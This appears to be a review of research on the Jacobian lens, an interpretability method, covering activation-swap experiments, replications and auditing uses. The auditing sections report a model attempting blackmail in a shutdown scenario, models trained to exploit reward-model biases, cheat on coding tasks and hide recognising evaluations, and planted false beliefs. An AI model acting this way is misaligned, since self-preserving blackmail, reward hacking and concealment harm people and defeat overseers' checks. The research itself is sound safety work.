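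The R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 for the word "sushi" in a question about a capital city, while the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens had it below rank 1,000. Across five kinds of prompt, the R-lens put the intermediate concept among the top ten tokens more often than the Jacobian lens did. This gain grew with model size. It was largest in a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters and absent in the smallest models of each type.

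Early readouts of this kind could simply reflect associations of the current word, since "sushi" suggests Japan in almost any text. An ablation test on 30 two-step questions helps answer this objection. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction. When the researchers removed directions only in the first half of the layers, this pattern didn't hold in two smaller mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs. At least in the larger models, early layers seem to contain usable concepts that the Jacobian lens doesn't show.

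Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different source of noise. Some source positions contribute very noisy gradients, and the ordinary average gives them full weight. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits one Jacobian per group and combines these with learned weights, which mostly discard groups with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens, and the result is still one matrix per layer. In preliminary results, they report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. Because its weights are learned, it partly depends on a training objective, as the tuned lens does. Yan and colleagues' filter avoids that, but it selects by size alone and can't distinguish a consistent strong effect from an erratic one.

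### Models that reuse their layers

The further a layer is from the lens's target, the more the individual Jacobians differ from one another. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied this in models that run the same layers several times, counting each use of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times and feeds the encoded input back in each time. They used the ordinary Qwen3.6-27B for comparison.

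Ouro's average Jacobian had a size of 1.24 one block before the target but only 0.13 to 0.3 more than one loop away, on a scale where the identity matrix has size 1. With an average Jacobian spanning 39 layers of Qwen, the lens's top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time. But the same matrix carried "Italy" to its target in a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". A few directions on which the texts agree can survive averaging when almost everything else cancels, as Ostrow and colleagues' theory suggests.

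In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed "Italy" from the second loop onwards. The concept was present, but an average Jacobian couldn't carry it from one loop into the next, even though average Jacobians carried the rest of the activation across that boundary better than across Qwen's 39 layers. Wang and Reid attribute the loss to training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token. Each loop converts its content into that form, and the next loop converts it back with a non-linear step. The comparison uses only one riddle, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

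Huginn has no such requirement between its repetitions, but a lens there works only within about two repetitions of its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the fourth repetition ranked "Tokyo" first at the second and third, and one aimed at the eighth ranked it first at the seventh. The answer was therefore present throughout, though no single lens could show it at every repetition. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding the input back in after the seventh repetition, the answer's rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in one repetition, then to around 40,000. The model seems to recompute the answer from the input each time instead of storing it.

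The average Jacobian over a long stretch of a network generally can't be found by multiplying the averages over shorter stretches. For a single text, the chain rule makes the Jacobian over two consecutive stretches the product of their Jacobians, but the average of these products equals the product of the averages only if the two Jacobians don't vary together across texts. The cosine similarity between the average of the products and the product of the averages was 0.94 to 1.00 in Ouro, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn.

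Differences in how far lenses are from the layers they are applied to can also create false trends. With four lenses at unequal distances from Huginn's layers, concepts seemed to accumulate as the model repeated its core. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every repetition, the number of active concepts stayed between 31 and 44 across most of the network.

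## Interventions and audits that test the Jacobian lens

A list of plausible tokens doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts they name. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing activations along the lens's directions and checking whether the output changes to match. They have also tried the lens on practical questions, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and in a few cases they could check the results independently.

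### Exchanging two coordinates

The main intervention in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. To turn "spider" into "ant", one puts the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and computes

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

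The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each vector in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $(2.6, 0.8, 5)$. The amounts are 2 and 1, because twice the first vector plus the second gives $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$. After the swap, the activation is $(2.2, 1.6, 5)$. Dot products would have given 2.6 and 2.2, which are both too high because each includes a contribution from the other vector.

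Gurnee and colleagues usually make the exchange at every token position and over a range of layers. The exchange is a patch along chosen directions, so it could in principle activate a dormant direction, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments. The risk is lower here because the directions come from an average over unrelated texts, and nobody searched for directions that change a particular answer.

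### Naming a concept

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "Soccer", the researchers swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and it said "Rugby" instead. They repeated this over 14 categories, using only replacements that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

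The researchers then tested whether any other representation of the concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping along it succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

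Much of this follows from how the lens works. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that, on average, raises the output for "Rugby", so adding it should make the model say "Rugby". The weak result for the remainder is partly expected too, because the split removes the J-lens vectors that best match the concept, probably including the one for its own name. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which direction is more effective at equal strength, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

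The results of two other experiments are harder to attribute to how the lens is constructed. In one, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The model named the concept in most trials, but only at the point in its answer where it identified the thought. A general bias towards the word "lightning" would have affected earlier parts of the answer too. The report also depended on particular attention heads. Disabling the 1% of heads that best carry J-lens vectors between positions cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

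The other experiment used sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. When asked to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe, the model normally avoids "France". Across 63 items, removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept between 38 and 54% of the model's depth made the model fail to avoid that concept about five times as often, although it could still name the concept when asked to. If the vector only promoted the word, removing it should have made the model say "France" less often, as happened when the researchers removed it between 75 and 92% depth.

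### Changing an unspoken step

A stronger test swaps a concept that the model's answer depends on but that never appears in its output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers. After the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", the model answers 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors changed the answer substantially less often in all three models.

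The effect also occurs in poetry. When the first line of a couplet ended in "night", Sonnet ended the second with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

To check whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same step, Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of vectors without the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split each vector as before, this time with 25 J-lens vectors. The J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

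| What the researchers swapped | Naming: replacement in top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The second column covers 90 questions. The remainder did much better on these than in the naming test, so it carries information about the intermediate step that the model can use. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from copying the change into the J-space. This suggests that the model uses the lens's directions to get from the intermediate concept to the answer, even though most of the concept's representation lies outside them.

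### Similar vectors as a rival explanation

The swap could also work without a second step of reasoning. Nanda suggests this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could then add "French" and "capital" separately and arrive at "Paris" without first identifying the country. Exchanging "France" for "China" would produce "Beijing" by the same addition. A simpler version is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

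Simple addition could also explain an otherwise impressive result. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same exchange of "France" for "China" correctly changed the capital, the language or the continent, depending on the prompt.

Timing provides better evidence. If swapping "France" worked only because it contained some "Paris", swapping either word should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda thinks this makes both versions unlikely. However, the comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, so the model may still answer some of the other questions by addition.

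Some interventions work even though the exchanged words have no obvious similarity to the model's answers. In one prompt, the model's last choice was A and the outcome had made it either happy or sad, so it had to repeat the choice or switch accordingly. The lens showed words for repeating or switching at the end of the prompt, and exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both directions. "Switch" has no fixed connection to the letter B and leads to it only because the last choice was A.

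In a similar test with the arithmetic prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=", the lens showed the intermediate values 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because the model still had different operations to carry out. In Opus 4.5, the researchers also changed these values without the lens, using vectors built by averaging activations. Changing the first value worked at about 71% depth and changing the second worked at about 79%, the depths at which the lens had shown them.

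### Where swaps fail

A broader test gave weaker results. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps within sets of four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, using four questions for each set. The right answer came first in 76 of 192 swaps (40%), and doubling the change raised this to 101. Success depended heavily on the category, with 42 of 48 swaps working for countries and none for number words.

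Failures were most common when the original activation was not very similar to the J-lens vector for the concept. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When an intervention failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the intended answer often appeared lower in its ranking.

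A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question about it, continue the text or detect a switch of language. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its answer about a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage and still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so the "Spanish" in the readout does not explain the continuation. The pattern held over eight passages.

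The lens can also make the opposite error and miss information the model is using. Sonnet can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did so, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Sonnet was asked for the length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The information was available in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

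Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position had similarly selective effects. When the removal was most extensive, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a text. The researchers kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to say, so the loss wasn't simply a failure to produce the answer. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

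Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to the one between conscious and automatic processing in people. Dehaene and colleagues see close parallels but urge caution. None of these tests depends on the comparison.

### Replication on Qwen

In repeating many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team left out the first four tokens of each text when computing the lens, because their activations were unusually large. The results in Nanda's review are mixed:

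| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated for both readouts and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Unnamed ideas evoked by a passage | Low scores, but judged a success after reading examples |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
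| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts matters most because it removes the main evidence against the rival explanation in this model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, which could be related by simple addition. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. For now, the strongest evidence of multi-step reasoning comes from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

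The replication shows that the method is practical. Nanda reads the original tests as showing that a lens computed from ten texts works almost as well as one computed from a thousand, with a hundredth of the computation, and that even one text gives a respectable lens. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the team computed a lens from four texts in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. This lens seemed to perform reasonably, but the team did little checking.

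### Finding variables and finding algorithms

The lens can show that 21 is present without showing how the model added 4 and 17. Nanda distinguishes techniques that find variables (the values a model stores) from techniques that find algorithms (the steps that turn one value into the next). The lens finds variables. Researchers can sometimes infer the steps by watching and changing the variables, but the lens doesn't show the steps directly.

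Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an attribution graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors. In the arithmetic example, the node for 42 received input from 21 and from a node for "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7, so the model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation. The graph showed 21 already computed, but not the addition that produced it, and replacing 4 or 17 with another number had essentially no effect. Most of the influence on the output passed through unlabeled remainder nodes, which contain everything outside the J-space.

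A possible exception is the group of Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", which appeared when Qwen read ambiguous text. When Nanda's team pushed activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns, rhymes and other wordplay less often. The tokens may therefore indicate that the model is working out what kind of text it is reading, which is closer to a step in a computation than a stored value. The evidence is preliminary because the team chose prompts in which the tokens were prominent, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

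### Auditing cases

Anthropic's researchers also used the lens to look for unstated motives and suspicions in Claude models. In one test, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional".

To see whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

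Nanda considers this kind of experiment less reliable because the model writes a long response after the intervention. Removing the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write that word, and a response that never mentions a test may develop differently. Banning the words from the output might have had a similar effect, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Nanda still expects some real effect.

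Another experiment has a better control. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted it, then tested it without interruptions. On a benchmark where the model has to summarise work that includes a fabricated bug, the training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, but left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second benchmark, removing such vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so more than half of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of the removal.

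In other cases the lens suggested an explanation a reader might have missed. Opus 4.5 once ignored search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens readout at those results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda writes that this explanation wouldn't have come to mind on a first reading.

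Two tests used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the reward models that score responses during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a model without that training, and the logit lens didn't show them in either category of token. Nanda finds this impressive but notes that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic almost everywhere, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models.

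The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its readouts but hardly ever in those of a normal model. These words were already common when the model had been trained only on documents describing how to cheat, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The readout may reflect the content of those documents as well as the model's tendency to cheat.

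People selected most of these examples by reading the lens's output, which contains thousands of tokens for a long transcript. The case studies don't report how often similarly suspicious words appear in harmless transcripts. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Comparison with other auditing tools

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an AI agent that judged 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. The agent could request a readout at any token. Other versions of the agent used sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

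The lens agent did modestly better than the sparse-autoencoder agent on four claims and worse on one. It performed about as well as the NLA agent on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, the lens agent scored 4.5 and 6.0, while the NLA agent scored 10.0 and 9.9.

The correct answers came from an earlier analysis based on NLAs, which favours the NLA agent. In one disputed transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the NLA analysis, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens agent found no Russian tokens at those positions and answered that the model had not. Either the lens missed something or the NLA description was wrong, but the scoring counts the disagreement as the lens's mistake. The comparison also lacks an agent that reads only the transcript, so it doesn't show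 how much any of the tools helped.

A larger test measured the model's recognition of evaluations by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens readout and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. The NLA method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken recognition. The lens score separated these from the unflagged positions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853.

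That is well above chance, but the score would still produce many false alarms because flagged positions are so rare. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the rest, or roughly 6,500 false alarms for 99 correct detections. The score could help choose transcripts for closer reading, but a single high value would be weak evidence that a position belongs to the flagged group.

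The score changed as expected when researchers intervened: it rose when they steered the model towards treating a task as a test, and it fell on all 11 sets of prompts that they rewrote to look more realistic, although the drop was clear on only eight. However, only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary chat conversations from real use.

### Checks with independent labels

Agreement between the lens and an NLA doesn't prove that either is right, since both read the same activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the lens against a behavioural label, the sign "§", which they trained Qwen3.5-27B to add to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They also trained the model to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

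Every detection method was fitted on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. The methods included 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, ten linear probes, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model that answer questions about an activation. Each method read the activations at 11 points before the sign appeared. None of the three types of method consistently did better than chance.

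This is the clearest negative result for the lens as a detector, though the label has limits. When the system prompt identified the model but didn't mention testing, the sign appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Without that hint, the sign mostly marks obvious test questions.

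The training may also have made the task unusually hard for this lens. The lens detects what a model is disposed to say, and Donnelly and colleagues had trained the model not to say that it recognised an evaluation. If the training also weakened the corresponding J-space directions, the model could still recognise tests in a form that the lens can't detect. The failure would still matter for auditing, because auditors most need to detect models that conceal their recognition. This explanation also wouldn't account for the failure of the other methods.

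Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, had more success with a different question. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a special tag in its prompt as true, using documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in the tag. They used the lens to check for unspoken disbelief by measuring how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers.

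The original model showed these words far more often when its prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. Models trained on documents about one false fact showed them for other false facts but not for the one they were trained on. The lens thus gave the expected result in cases where the researchers had good reason to know the answer. The model trained with tags showed these words as rarely for a new false fact as for a true one.

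Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the model doesn't internally regard the statement as false, but two of their other findings suggest a weaker conclusion. The trained models also showed fewer of these words when a false statement appeared outside the tag, so the training may have partly suppressed the words in general. And the model gave up its tagged beliefs more readily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did, although their lens readouts were about equally low. The words can reveal disbelief when they appear, but a low count doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a belief.
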